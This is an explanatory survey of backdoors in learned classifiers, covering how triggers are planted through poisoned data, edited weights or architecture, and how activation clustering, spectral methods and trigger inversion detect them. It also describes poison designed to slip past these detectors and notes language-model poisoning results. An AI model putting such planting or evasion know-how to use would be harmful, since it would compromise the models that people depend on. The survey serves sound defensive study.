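# Detecting hidden or backdoored behaviour in learned classifiers

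## Backdoors in classifiers and why ordinary testing misses them

A classifier is a trained model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, it might label a photograph of a road sign as "stop sign" or "speed limit". A backdoor is behaviour that someone has planted in the model and that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. The model performs as its owner expects on all other inputs. Few organisations build their models entirely by themselves. Most download a finished model, pay another company to train one, or train on data from the open web, and each of these gives an outsider a chance to plant a backdoor.

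### A stop sign with a sticker on it

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) started the field with a neural network that classified US road signs as stop signs, speed-limit signs or warning signs. The dataset contained 8,612 photographs.

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic. The image enters as a list of numbers, and each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a set of weights, adds some constants and passes the result through a simple non-linear function φ. In symbols, layer i computes

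a_i = φ(w_i · a_(i−1) + b_i)

where a_(i−1) is the output of the layer before. The values a_i are the activations, and they differ from one input to the next. The weights w_i and constants b_i stay fixed once training is over, and they make up most of what a person gets when downloading a model. The last layer produces one score per class, scaled so that the scores add up to one, and the class with the highest score is the answer. Training is a search for weights that make these answers agree with the labels on a large set of examples.

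Nothing in that search distinguishes a correct label from a falsified one. Gu and colleagues added training images of signs with a sticker about the size of a Post-it note at the bottom, and labelled the stickered stop signs as speed-limit signs. The sticker is the trigger, and each altered or mislabelled training image is a poisoned example. The target class is the class that the backdoored model assigns to inputs carrying the trigger, in this case "speed limit". The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that the model assigns to the target class. Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, write it as Pr[f(T(x)) = y_target], where f is the model and T is the operation that adds the trigger to a test image x. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test images that the model classifies correctly.

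Gu and colleagues trained one network for each of three stickers and compared them with an honestly trained network. All figures are percentages.

| | Honest network | Yellow square | Bomb picture | Flower picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy on clean signs | 90.0 | 89.3 | 87.1 | 90.2 |
| Accuracy on clean speed-limit signs | 88.3 | 82.9 | 76.3 | 84.7 |
| Stickered stop signs classified as speed-limit signs | – | 90.3 | 94.2 | 93.7 |

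The network with the flower backdoor was slightly more accurate on clean signs than the network without a backdoor. A buyer who ran the usual check, average accuracy on a held-out set, would have accepted any of the three. The team also stuck a yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. A backdoored network labelled the photo as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

In the middle row of the table, however, the bomb version lost twelve points of accuracy on clean speed-limit signs, a drop that mostly disappears in the average. Only someone with an honest network to compare against could have noticed it, and a buyer who has outsourced the training usually has no such network. Backdoors also don't reliably leave such a trace. In the same paper's experiments on handwritten digits, with a single bright pixel as the trigger, the error on clean images was never more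 than 0.17 percentage points above the honest network's, and in some cases it was lower.

The backdoor was easier to see in the sign classifier's activations than in its test results. Gu and colleagues found groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer that became active only when the sticker was present. The backdoor also partly survived when they retrained the final layers on Swedish road signs. The new model scored 74.9% on clean signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger, compared with 72.7% and 70.2% for the equivalent model without a backdoor. Most detection methods start from the fact that a behaviour must be encoded somewhere in the model even if it doesn't appear in the test results.

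### How a backdoor gets in

*Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025) distinguishes three ways to plant a backdoor. An attacker can poison the training data, as in the stop-sign example. An attacker with access to the model can manipulate its weights. An attacker who controls the network's design can change the architecture, for instance by adding a branch that stays inactive until the trigger appears.

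Work since 2017 has made each route look more practical. On the data route, poisoned images made up at least 10% of the training data in the digit experiments of Gu and colleagues. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters and found that the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs hardly changes with model size. The poisoned share of the data therefore shrinks as the dataset grows, which makes the poison harder to find by sampling. On the weights route, Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021), in *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, kept the attack success rate above 96% on four datasets and four network designs without poisoning any data. A clean training set therefore does not rule out a backdoor in a model whose weights someone else could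 have changed.

Architectural backdoors are the hardest to remove. Childress and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers reset every weight and retrained on clean images. The architectural backdoor still worked 96.2% of the time, while the success rate of an ordinary backdoor of the 2017 type fell below 2%. In *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2022), a similar backdoor survived a change of task from classifying everyday objects to classifying celebrity faces. The trigger then made the model classify every face as Will Smith.

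It is less clear whether they are hard to *find*. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of a US intelligence research programme called TrojAI, consider them the easier kind to discover, because a buyer can compare the network's definition with the published design. Childress and colleagues cite a user study in which only 37% of professional reviewers noticed an inserted branch. These claims can both be right, because comparison works when a trusted original exists, while reading unfamiliar code for something odd works much less well.

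### Adversarial examples and learned shortcuts

Two other things can make a classifier fail in much the same way. One is the adversarial example, an input altered to fool an honestly trained model. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), black and white stickers on a real stop sign produced the wrong answer the attackers had chosen in 100% of laboratory images and 84.8% of video frames from a moving car. To someone at the roadside, this would look the same as the BadNets attack. But an attacker using an adversarial example has to compute a pattern that happens to work on an existing network, whereas one using a backdoor freely picks a pattern and then makes a network that responds to it.

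That order also affects who can exploit the weakness. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) points out that anyone may be able to exploit naturally occurring adversarial examples, whereas the backdoors it constructs work only for people who hold a secret key. A trigger as simple as a Post-it note lacks this protection, since anyone who hears about it can use it. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), the US standards agency's taxonomy by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, also lists backdoors and adversarial examples as separate classes of attack. They are much harder to tell apart in detection. Reese and colleagues note that a small patch that flips a model's answer could be evidence of either, and that false alarms from ordinary misclassification were a problem throughout their programme.

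Backdoors also resemble shortcuts that a classifier learns by accident. If the cows in the training photographs nearly always stand on grass, a classifier may treat grass as evidence of a cow, even though nobody planted that association. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) gives examples from two standard image collections, where adding a tennis ball to a picture can push a model's answer to "tennis ball" and adding antlers can push it to "deer". *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) documents many such natural triggers, which are patterns that affect a clean model as a planted trigger would affect a backdoored one.

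Khaddaj and colleagues then deliberately made a trigger that resembled a natural feature. They pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cat photographs in a training set and kept the label "cat". The resulting model was more likely to predict "cat" when a hat appeared on something else. Yet each poisoned example was a correctly labelled picture of a cat in a hat, and a detector that flagged it would need some basis for not flagging the tennis balls too. They conclude that a trigger is indistinguishable from a natural feature without some assumption about the data or the attack.

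Whether a behaviour counts as a backdoor depends partly on who put it there and why, and no measurement of a model reveals that. Every detector therefore assumes something measurable about backdoors, such as that the trigger is small or that poisoned examples are separated from the others in the network's activations. Khaddaj and colleagues review the existing defences and find that each makes such an assumption and that some kind of backdoor violates it. Their own method assumes that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset, meaning the one whose presence in the training examples most changes the model's predictions. They argue that if another feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger.

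### Three questions a detector can answer

People use "backdoor detection" for three different jobs, and a method that does one of them well may be useless for the others.

A defender who has downloaded or bought a model needs to find out whether it is backdoored. The defender can inspect the weights and architecture and may have a few clean examples, but has no access to the training data. TrojAI concentrated on this situation because it is the usual one for organisations that acquire models from outside. Measuring how well a detection method works requires a large collection of models already known to be clean or backdoored. *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (2026) uses 382 clean and 4,320 backdoored image classifiers.

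A defender can try to determine whether each training example is poisoned. This assumes the defender has the full training set and normally also a model trained on it, or the means to train one. If the poisoned examples are identified accurately, the defender can delete them and retrain. This doesn't help against an attacker who edited the weights or the architecture, since there may be no poisoned examples to find.

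A defender who runs the model can check each input for a trigger as it arrives, however the backdoor was inserted. One advantage is that any trigger is present in the input being checked. But the check can detect an attack only as it happens, and mistakes affect ordinary users. *BackdoorIDS* (2026), a method for screening the inputs of pretrained vision models, cut the success rate of one attack to 7.59%, while accuracy on clean inputs fell to 55.95%.

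Some defenders have even less access. Abbasi and colleagues note that a customer who uses a model through a web service may only be able to send queries and read the answers.

For all three jobs, a detector usually produces a score, with higher scores being more suspicious, and somebody has to choose a threshold above which to raise an alarm. The false positive rate is the share of clean cases that the detector flags at that threshold. The AUC (area under the curve) doesn't depend on a chosen threshold. It is the probability that the detector scores a random backdoored case above a random clean one, so 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. Suppose three backdoored models score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three clean models score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The backdoored model scores higher in seven of the nine possible pairs of one backdoored and one clean model, so the AUC is about 0.78. With a threshold of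 0.5, the detector catches two of the three backdoored models and flags one of the three clean ones, a false positive rate of 33%.

A monitor can have a good AUC and still have a false positive rate too high for practical use. If it flags 1% of clean inputs, it will raise ten thousand false alarms for every million clean images a service handles in a day.

### What random testing can rule out

It is tempting to think that more testing would solve the problem. Suppose a bad behaviour occurs on a fraction p of inputs. A single random test misses it with probability 1 − p, and n independent tests all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of seeing it at least once is

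1 − (1 − p)^n.

If a behaviour appears in one test in a million, the chance that a million tests all miss it is (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or about 0.37. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about three million tests.

The same formula also gives an upper bound on the failure probability p when a model passes every test. If a model passes 3,000 random tests, the 95% upper bound on p is the value at which a run with no failures would have only a 5% chance of happening. Solving (1 − p)^3000 = 0.05 gives p ≈ 0.001, so the failure could still occur on about one in every thousand inputs. Statisticians call the shortcut of using 3/n as the upper bound after n tests with no events the rule of three, which *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Medical researchers use it to interpret drug trials in which no patient had a particular side effect, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*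 warns against concluding from zero events that the drug does not cause the effect.

This arithmetic may overstate the tester's chances, because it assumes that triggers turn up by chance at some steady rate. If a trigger consists of twenty pixels, each of which has to be black or white in a set arrangement, and a tester feeds the model random black-and-white images, the trigger appears about once in a million images. With forty pixels, it appears about once in a trillion. Testing on real photographs may be no better. Before planting their single-pixel trigger, Gu and colleagues checked that the corner they had chosen was dark in every clean digit image. For that test set p was zero, so running more of it could not have revealed the backdoor.

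An upper bound of one in a thousand holds only for inputs like the ones in the test, and an attacker does not choose inputs at random. When someone puts stickers on stop signs, the relevant rate is the attack success rate, which was above 90% for all three stickers.

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compares ways to estimate rare behaviour with fewer tests. Wu and Hilton chose outputs of small language models with probabilities between one in a hundred thousand and one in a billion, as measured from about 4.3 billion samples, and then allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs of the model. With that few runs, plain sampling almost always gives an estimate of zero, whether the true probability is 10^−10 or 10^−20. Importance sampling worked best. It draws inputs from a different distribution that favours the rare output, then weights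 each result to correct for the change. However, it fails if it doesn't find any inputs that produce the behaviour.

Parulekar and Liu (2026) report in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that importance sampling still often finds no input that produces the rarest outputs, and so estimates their probability as zero. Their alternative works on the network's activations instead of its inputs. It splits a very unlikely event into a series of moderately unlikely steps, estimates the probability of each step, and multiplies the estimates. For example, six successive steps with a one-in-ten chance each give a one-in-a-million chance overall. On the same kind of small models, this method often beat the strongest earlier one when underestimates and overestimates counted equally. When underestimates counted for much more, as they might in a safety audit, the earlier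 method could do better because it tends to overestimate.

To find a backdoor with either approach, an investigator must specify in advance which output to worry about and what kind of input to expect. The newer approach also depends on a statistical description of the activations that ordinary inputs produce, so a backdoor that stays inactive on those inputs is presumably close to its worst case.

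## Finding poisoned training examples from a model's activations

If a backdoor was introduced through the training data, the dataset contains examples that carry the trigger. A defender who has the data can search for these examples instead of guessing what the trigger looks like, but they are hard to find among thousands of clean ones.

The best-known methods for finding poisoned training examples examine the network's activations. The backdoored road-sign classifier labels an ordinary speed-limit sign "speed limit" because of how the sign looks, but gives a stickered stop sign the same label because of the sticker. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) argues that inputs given the same label for different reasons should produce different activations. The activations of training examples in a clean class would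 then form one group, and those in a poisoned class would form two. Researchers call this the latent separability assumption, where "latent" refers to the network's internal values.

### Splitting each class in two

In Chen and colleagues' method, activation clustering, the defender trains a network on the untrusted data, runs every training example through it and records the activations of the last hidden layer, just before the class scores. Working on one class at a time, the defender then compresses each example's activations to ten numbers, because distances become less informative when each point consists of thousands of numbers. The 2-means algorithm places two centres among the class's points, assigns each point to the nearer centre and moves each centre to the average of its points, repeating the last two steps until nothing changes.

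2-means always returns two groups, even for a clean class, so the defender still has to decide whether either group is poisoned. The team's most reliable test trains a new network without the suspect group, then uses it to classify that group. The new network mostly classifies real speed-limit signs as speed-limit signs, but it tends to classify stickered stop signs as stop signs. The test divides the number of examples that get their given label by the number that get the most common other label, and a ratio below one suggests poison. Across ten classes, the ratio was at most 0.13 for poisoned groups and at least 3.54 for clean ones.

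The drawback is having to train a second network. Comparing the sizes of the two groups takes less computation. Poison usually forms a small group and clean classes tend to split more evenly, but some clean classes split 70/30. The silhouette score, a standard measure of how well two clusters fit the data, was less dependable. Two poisoned classes scored 0.09 and 0.10, while some clean classes scored 0.11.

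Detection was close to perfect. With 10% of each class of handwritten digits poisoned, the method sorted 99.97% of examples correctly, compared with 58.6% when the team clustered the raw pixels. It made no mistakes on road signs with 15% or 33% poison, or on film reviews with 10% of the negative class poisoned. These poisoning rates are high, though. On the road signs, the team could not plant a working backdoor with 10% poison or less, so they could not test detection at those rates.

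They also checked whether natural variety within a class would mislead the method. They merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class, poisoned it with 4s, 5s and 6s, and still sorted 99.9% of examples correctly. Their explanation is that training forces a network to tell a 4 from a 7, but not a 7 from an 8 when both have the same label. Poison taken from another class therefore produces activations near that class's. This explanation doesn't cover poison whose labels are correct, because those images don't come from another class.

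### Scoring examples along one direction

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, score each example instead of splitting the class into groups. For each class, the procedure is as follows:

1. Record the activations h_i of every example at a chosen layer of the trained network.
2. Centre them by subtracting the class average: c_i = h_i − h̄.
3. Find the direction v along which the centred activations vary most. This is the top singular vector of the matrix whose rows are the c_i.
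4. Give each example the score s_i = (c_i · v)², its squared distance from the average along v.
5. Remove the examples with the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as the largest number of poisoned examples the defender expects. Then retrain from scratch.

Suppose a class has 95 clean examples at 0 along v and 5 poisoned ones at 10. The average is 0.5, so each clean example scores 0.25 and each poisoned one scores 90.25.

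This works only if v points towards the poison. Let ε be the poisoned share of the class, and let Δ be the difference between the average activations of the poisoned and clean examples. The gap between the groups adds ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖² to the variance along Δ. If each group has a variance of at most σ² in every direction, Tran and colleagues prove that the method separates them whenever

‖Δ‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε.

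"Separates" here means that, for some threshold, less than a fraction ε of the clean examples lie above it and less than a fraction ε of the poisoned examples lie below it.

With σ = 1, the condition requires a shift of √(6/0.05), or about 11, when 5% of the class is poisoned, about 24 at 1%, and about 77 at 0.1%. The required shift grows because a few examples contribute little variance unless they lie very far from the rest. For a finite dataset, the proof uses a constant of 10 instead of 6, which raises the required shift to about 14 at 5% and 100 at 0.1%.

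The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the method may work with smaller shifts. The guarantee also allows many clean examples to be deleted. If 5% of a class is poisoned and nearly 5% of the clean examples exceed the threshold, about half of the deleted examples are clean.

Tran and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs with 5,000 training images in each of ten classes. They added 250 or 500 poisoned images to one class. After one round of removal, between 0 and 57 of the 250 remained, and between 0 and 7 of the 500. The retrained networks gave the attacker's answer about as rarely as a network trained on clean data. In one case, adding poisoned images of cars labelled as cats raised the largest singular value from 1,017 to 1,884 but the next largest only from 892 to 1,031. The same calculation on raw pixels failed. The team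 attributes the difference to training, which they say amplifies the trigger because the trigger alone is strong evidence for the label.

### Recovering weaker signals

The direction in which a class varies most may be unrelated to the poison. Photographs of deer, for example, differ in many ways that affect the activations. Suppose clean activations have a variance of 100 along direction A and 1 along direction B, and 5% of the examples are poisoned and shifted by 6 along B. The shift raises the variance along B by 0.05 × 0.95 × 36 ≈ 1.7, to 2.7. The top singular vector still points along A, so the method misses the poison.

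*SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) proposes solving this by whitening the activations, which means rescaling them so that clean data varies equally in every direction. In the example, A and B would then have variances of 1 and 2.7, and the poison would stand out.

To do this, the defender needs to know how the clean data varies, but has only a mixture of clean and poisoned data. Whitening with the mixture's own covariance (the table of variances and covariances between activations) would also rescale the poison's contribution and leave both directions with a variance of 1. *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) shows that the top direction is then no more likely to point toward the poison than anywhere else. SPECTRE therefore uses a robust estimate of the clean covariance, which it gets by repeatedly discarding points that lie further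 out than a bell-shaped distribution would predict.

The robust estimate needs far more examples than a class contains when each example has 4,096 activations, so the method first reduces the number of dimensions, choosing how many to keep for each dataset. After whitening, it scores each example by a weighted combination of directions, with more weight on those along which the activations still vary unusually. In a test with 250 poisoned images carrying a wave pattern, the method removed 2 of them without whitening, 105 with ordinary whitening and 248 with robust whitening.

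Hayase and colleagues compared the methods on CIFAR-10 with a single-pixel trigger. They labelled altered pictures of trucks as deer and added them to the 5,000 clean deer images. The last three columns give the number of poisoned images each method removed.

| Poisoned images added | Attack success with no defence | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 94.2% | 471 | 375 | 500 |
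| 250 | 89.0% | 103 | 54 | 249 |
| 125 | 62.7% | 0 | 11 | 122 |
| 62 | 33.1% | 0 | 2 | 59 |
| 31 | 7.5% | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| 15 | 0.1% | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Activation clustering had an advantage here because the researchers specified which of its two groups contained more poison. Spectral signatures did worse with 250 poisoned images than in the original experiments, so the result evidently depends on the details of the attack. With 125 poisoned images, it removed only clean images, and the attack success rate rose to 83.4% after retraining. Each figure comes from a single training run, so some of that rise may be due to chance.

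SPECTRE also failed in three cases when Hayase and colleagues used a more varied trigger and other pairs of classes. In each case it removed at most one of 125 poisoned images, and the retrained networks still gave the attacker's answer for between 21% and 67% of triggered images. The researchers suspect that the clean and poisoned activations had already merged before the layer they were examining.

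### Which layer to look at

Researchers had mostly chosen which layer's activations to use by trial and error. Chen and colleagues got their best results on digits from the last hidden layer. Tran and colleagues reported results from a slightly earlier layer because using it removed the most poisoned images on average. A defender can't choose a layer this way without knowing which images are poisoned.

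In *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks by Layer-wise Feature Analysis*, Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and Li (2024) measured, at each layer of the network, how closely the activations of clean and triggered inputs matched the direction of the average for clean examples of the target class. In the second half of the network, clean inputs became more similar to that average first. Triggered inputs did so a few layers later, once the trigger took effect, and were sometimes just as similar by the last feature layer. The difference was largest at an earlier layer, which they call the critical layer.

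A defender can roughly locate this using only clean examples, by finding the layer where their similarity to the class average rises most. The defender then adds up an input's similarities at that layer and the two before it, and flags the input if the total is unusually low. The tests used inputs to a finished model, and the results are percentages averaged over six kinds of attack.

| | CIFAR-10: detected | CIFAR-10: false positives | German road signs: detected | German road signs: false positives |
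|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering | 96.9 | 31.8 | 24.7 | 12.3 |
| Critical-layer method | 98.1 | 1.3 | 100.0 | 5.9 |

Activation clustering detected 0.3% of triggered inputs in the simplest attack on the road signs, a small BadNets-type patch. In that setting, clean and triggered inputs overlapped at the layer defenders usually examine. So when activation clustering finds nothing, the two groups may still be separate at another layer. Jebreel and colleagues report that other detectors also improved with the layers chosen this way.

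### Do the groups always separate?

Under the standard attacks of the time, the activations of poisoned examples were mostly separable from those of clean ones. *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) tested six of these attacks on CIFAR-10, each with 150 poisoned images, about 3% of the target class. SPECTRE removed at least 96.4% of the poisoned images in every attack and only 0.2% of the clean images. Spectral signatures removed between 53.8% and 98.0% of the poisoned images. Activation clustering removed all of them in one attack, none in two others and about a third in the remaining three.

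The share of poisoned examples removed is a poor guide to whether the backdoor is gone. Spectral signatures removed 63.5% of the poisoned examples in one attack, and the attack success rate fell from 95.3% to 1.1%. In another attack it removed 62.9%, but the success rate stayed at 96.4%.

Qi and colleagues constructed poisoned data whose activations largely mixed with those of clean examples, and none of the four detectors they tried removed more than 13.3% of it. The researchers could still find a slight difference between the two groups when they used labels showing which examples were poisoned, but a defender doesn't have those labels.

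Some defenders change the training so that poison stands out more. *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples* (2022) introduced confusion training, which mixes in clean examples with random labels. The random labels disrupt how the network learns ordinary features, but it still learns the trigger. *LFPD* (Guo, Demontis and colleagues, 2024) tested this and other detectors on three attacks designed to make the activations of poisoned and clean examples harder to separate, with 0.3% of the CIFAR-10 training images poisoned. Detectors that rely on that separation had an AUC near or below 0.5. Confusion training caught all the poison in one attack with no false positives. In the other two it caught 79% and 66%, with false positive rates of 59% and 28%.

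Guo and colleagues' own method looks for small matching details between images and trains the network to give similar activations to images that share them, so images with the same trigger form a tight group. It found every poisoned image in all three attacks and flagged at most 0.3% of the clean ones. These results are probably optimistic, because the team set each detector's threshold using knowledge of which images were poisoned. The method also needs some clean images to start from.

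More recent evaluations are less encouraging for the older methods. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a review of defence evaluations, reports results for spectral filtering on a dataset with 100 classes. After filtering, the average attack success rate was 41% at 0.5% poison and 95% at 20%. The higher success rate at 20% is surprising because the separation condition is easier to meet when there is more poison. The review used each defence's default settings, which may partly explain the increase.

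False alarms on clean data are another problem. When Qi and colleagues ran spectral signatures on a dataset with no poison, the method deleted 15% of the images, and accuracy after retraining fell from 92.0% to 90.9%. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026), which combines the two methods for medical images, ranks spectral scores within each class and treats the top 10% as suspicious. This rule flags images in every class, so it can't show on its own whether a class contains poison. The clustering half needs an extra threshold to avoid reporting a suspicious group in every clean class, and some false positives remain even then.

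### Few poisoned examples, correct labels or no training set

In the single-pixel experiment, SPECTRE found none of the 15 poisoned images, but the backdoor did not work with so few. There is no general reason to expect that poison too scarce to detect will also be too scarce to do harm. If the nearly constant number of poisoned examples that Souly and colleagues found for language models also holds for classifiers, 250 poisoned images might be enough to plant a backdoor whether the class has 5,000 images or 250,000. The poisoned share would fall from about 5% to 0.1%, and the shift needed to guarantee detection would rise from 11 to 77. In models that process computer code, *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) reports a 100% attack success rate with 1% of the data poisoned.

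Correctly labelled poison is harder for a person to spot, because a picture of a deer labelled "deer" looks fine, but it isn't always harder for a detector. Hayase and colleagues tested three kinds of correctly labelled poison, each with 125 poisoned images. Spectral signatures removed 1, 0 and 28 of them, while SPECTRE removed all 125 each time. But *Checkerboard* (2026) describes a faint, correctly labelled kind on which spectral signatures flagged 15% of the clean CIFAR-10 images and none of the poisoned ones, which is worse than flagging images at random. According to the paper, this happened because the poisoned images did not form a distinct group.

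SPECTRE, activation clustering and spectral signatures require the training set, which people who download a finished model rarely have. Federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model without handing over their data, is an intermediate case. *SCRUB-FL* (2026) uses the spectral score as part of a defence for this setting, but computing the score still requires activations from examples of each class. The critical-layer method needs only the model and a few clean examples. It can flag a triggered input when one arrives, but it doesn't identify poisoned training examples for the model's owner to delete.

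## Reconstructing the trigger by optimisation

Someone who downloads a finished model can't search its training data for poisoned examples. But if the model has a backdoor, some pattern will move almost any image into the target class, and a defender can search for that pattern. Random guessing would take far too long for a trigger of, say, forty pixels. Trigger inversion starts from a rough guess and improves it in small steps. At each step, the defender uses the model's weights to calculate the gradient, which is how much each small change to the pattern would raise or lower the score of a chosen class.

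*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) turned trigger reconstruction into a test for backdoored models, and many later methods build on it. The defender needs the model, a set of correctly labelled clean images and a graphics processor, but doesn't need to know the trigger or the target class.

### A mask and a pattern for every class

Neural Cleanse represents a possible trigger as a pattern Δ and a mask m. The pattern contains a colour for every pixel. The mask contains a number between 0 and 1 for every pixel, which sets how far the pattern covers the original image. The stamped image is

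A(x) = (1 − m)·x + m·Δ

with the multiplication done pixel by pixel. If a pixel has brightness 0.2 in the image and 1.0 in the pattern, a mask value of 0 leaves it at 0.2, a value of 1 changes it to 1.0, and a value of 0.5 gives 0.6. A Post-it note corresponds to a mask with ones where the note is and zeros everywhere else. The values in between are there for the search, which needs to make small changes.

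For each class t, the defender looks for the m and Δ that minimise

Σ ℓ(f(A(x)), t) + λ·|m|

where the sum runs over the clean images x. The loss ℓ is large when the model f gives class t a low probability and close to zero when it gives class t a high one. |m| is the sum of the mask values, or roughly the number of pixels covered, and λ sets how heavily size counts. Wang and colleagues adjusted λ during the search so that the pattern still moved more than 99% of the clean images into class t.

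Without the size penalty, the search could succeed on any model by painting a picture of class t over the whole image. The penalty favours small masks, so the size of the mask it finds depends on whether the model has a shortcut to class t. Making a clean model classify every road sign as a speed-limit sign should require changing much of each image. If a 16-pixel sticker has the same effect, the search should find a mask not much larger than 16 pixels. The other classes in the same model still need large masks, so the defender repeats the search for every class and checks whether one mask is abnormally small.

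### How small is abnormally small?

Neural Cleanse compares each mask with the others by means of the median absolute deviation, or MAD. If s_i is the mask size for class i, then

MAD = median of |s_i − median(s)|

anomaly index of class i = |s_i − median(s)| / (1.4826 × MAD).

The constant 1.4826 makes the denominator match the standard deviation when mask sizes are normally distributed. The test flags a class only if its index is above 2 and its mask is smaller than the median.

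Suppose a model has ten classes with the mask sizes below. The median is 99, halfway between 98 and 100.

| Mask size | 95 | 102 | 98 | 110 | 105 | 90 | 100 | 97 | 103 | 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the median | 4 | 3 | 1 | 11 | 6 | 9 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 77 |

The sorted distances are 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 4, 6, 9, 11 and 77, so the MAD is 4 and the denominator is 1.4826 × 4 ≈ 5.93. The last class has an index of 77 / 5.93 ≈ 13, far above the threshold of 2. The next smallest mask, 90, has an index of about 1.5. With the ordinary mean and standard deviation, the last class would be less than three standard deviations from the mean, because its own value of 22 lowers the mean and raises the standard deviation.

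The defender applies the threshold of 2 to every class, which raises the chance of a false alarm. On a bell curve, about 2.3% of values lie more than two standard deviations below the middle. The chance that at least one of ten clean classes falls that low is 1 − 0.977^10, or about 21%.

### The original results

Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored models and their clean counterparts. They planted four of the backdoors themselves, using a white square that covered roughly 1% of the image. The other two models were face classifiers from an earlier attack, with triggers that covered 7%. All six backdoored models had an anomaly index above 3, and all the clean ones were below 2. The test flagged the true target class every time, but it also flagged 23 other classes in the YouTube model and one in the model with the large square.

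| Model | Classes | Pixels in the planted trigger | Size of the reconstructed mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 10 | 16 | 12.0 |
| German road signs | 43 | 16 | 14.7 |
| Faces from YouTube | 1,283 | 25 | 22.8 |
| Faces of public figures | 65 | 576 | 171.1 |
| Faces, large square | 2,622 | 3,481 | 311.2 |
| Faces, watermark | 2,622 | 3,598 | 574.2 |

In the first four models, the reconstructed trigger was in the same place as the planted one and looked similar. In the last two, it was in a different place, looked different and was six to eleven times smaller. Yet every reconstructed trigger worked on more than 97.5% of images. Inversion therefore finds a pattern that activates the backdoor, but not necessarily the one the attacker uses.

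The reconstructed trigger is enough to decide whether to trust a model, and often to repair it. The team stamped it on a fifth of the images in a clean training sample, kept the correct labels and retrained the models briefly. The original triggers' success rate fell from at least 97% to at most 6.7%. Retraining on clean images alone left the first four backdoors working more than 93% of the time.

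The test is weaker when the trigger is large. On the 32-by-32-pixel road signs, square triggers bigger than about 14 by 14 pixels needed masks at least as large as those of the clean classes. The test also assumes that most classes are clean. If the ten masks had sizes of 20, 22, 23, 24, 25, 100, 102, 103, 105 and 110, the median would be 62.5 and the MAD 40, so none of the five small masks would have an index above 0.72. In practice, the test could detect backdoors in up to 3 of the 10 digit classes and about 8 of the 43 road-sign classes. When more classes had backdoors, the search still reconstructed the triggers correctly, and only the comparison between classes failed.

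### Cheaper searches and more compact triggers

Neural Cleanse took 14.6 seconds per class on the YouTube model, or 5.2 hours in all, and the largest models could take up to 17 days. Some backdoors work only on images from a particular class, and to find these the defender has to search every pair of source and target classes. The YouTube model has about 1.6 million such pairs, which would take around nine months at the same speed.

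Wang and colleagues saved 75% of the time on this model by running a short search for every class and finishing only the most promising ones. This could miss the true target class if its search starts slowly. K-Arm, which Reese and colleagues describe in the TrojAI final report, doesn't permanently drop any class. It works on one class at a time, favouring those whose masks are small or shrinking quickly, but chooses partly at random so that it can return to neglected classes. In one TrojAI model, the target class's mask was larger than many others until the fifth round, then became the smallest. K-Arm cut scanning time by 62–99% compared with Neural Cleanse and another inversion method, and was slightly more accurate.

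TopoTrigger is designed to avoid reconstructing triggers as scattered specks. The size penalty in Neural Cleanse depends only on how many pixels the trigger covers, so twenty isolated pixels are penalised as much as a compact twenty-pixel sticker. TopoTrigger adds a penalty for separate pieces, using persistent homology, a branch of mathematics that tracks which pieces of a shape are connected. It also adds a term that favours variety, so that repeated searches produce different candidates instead of the same wrong one. A second neural network then uses the candidates' shapes, colours and success rates to predict whether the model is backdoored.

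Reese and colleagues report that both additions improved detection, and that the method clearly outperformed other published methods of the time on two TrojAI rounds. But the second network has to learn from models already known to be clean or backdoored. Its accuracy rose by about ten percentage points with each tenfold increase in the number of these models, and few defenders have a large collection of them.

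### Triggers with no fixed pixel pattern

Besides a sticker, a trigger can be a colour filter, a slight warping of the whole image, or a pattern that a program generates separately for each image. No single m and Δ can describe these, because the pixels that change, or the amounts by which they change, differ between images.

Wang, Mei and colleagues, in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, look for what such triggers have in common inside the network. Their method, FeatureRE, splits the model at its last convolutional layer. They observed that a certain group of activations at that layer took similar values for triggered images, whatever else the images contained. In geometry, points with some coordinates fixed and the others free form a flat surface, which the team calls a hyperplane.

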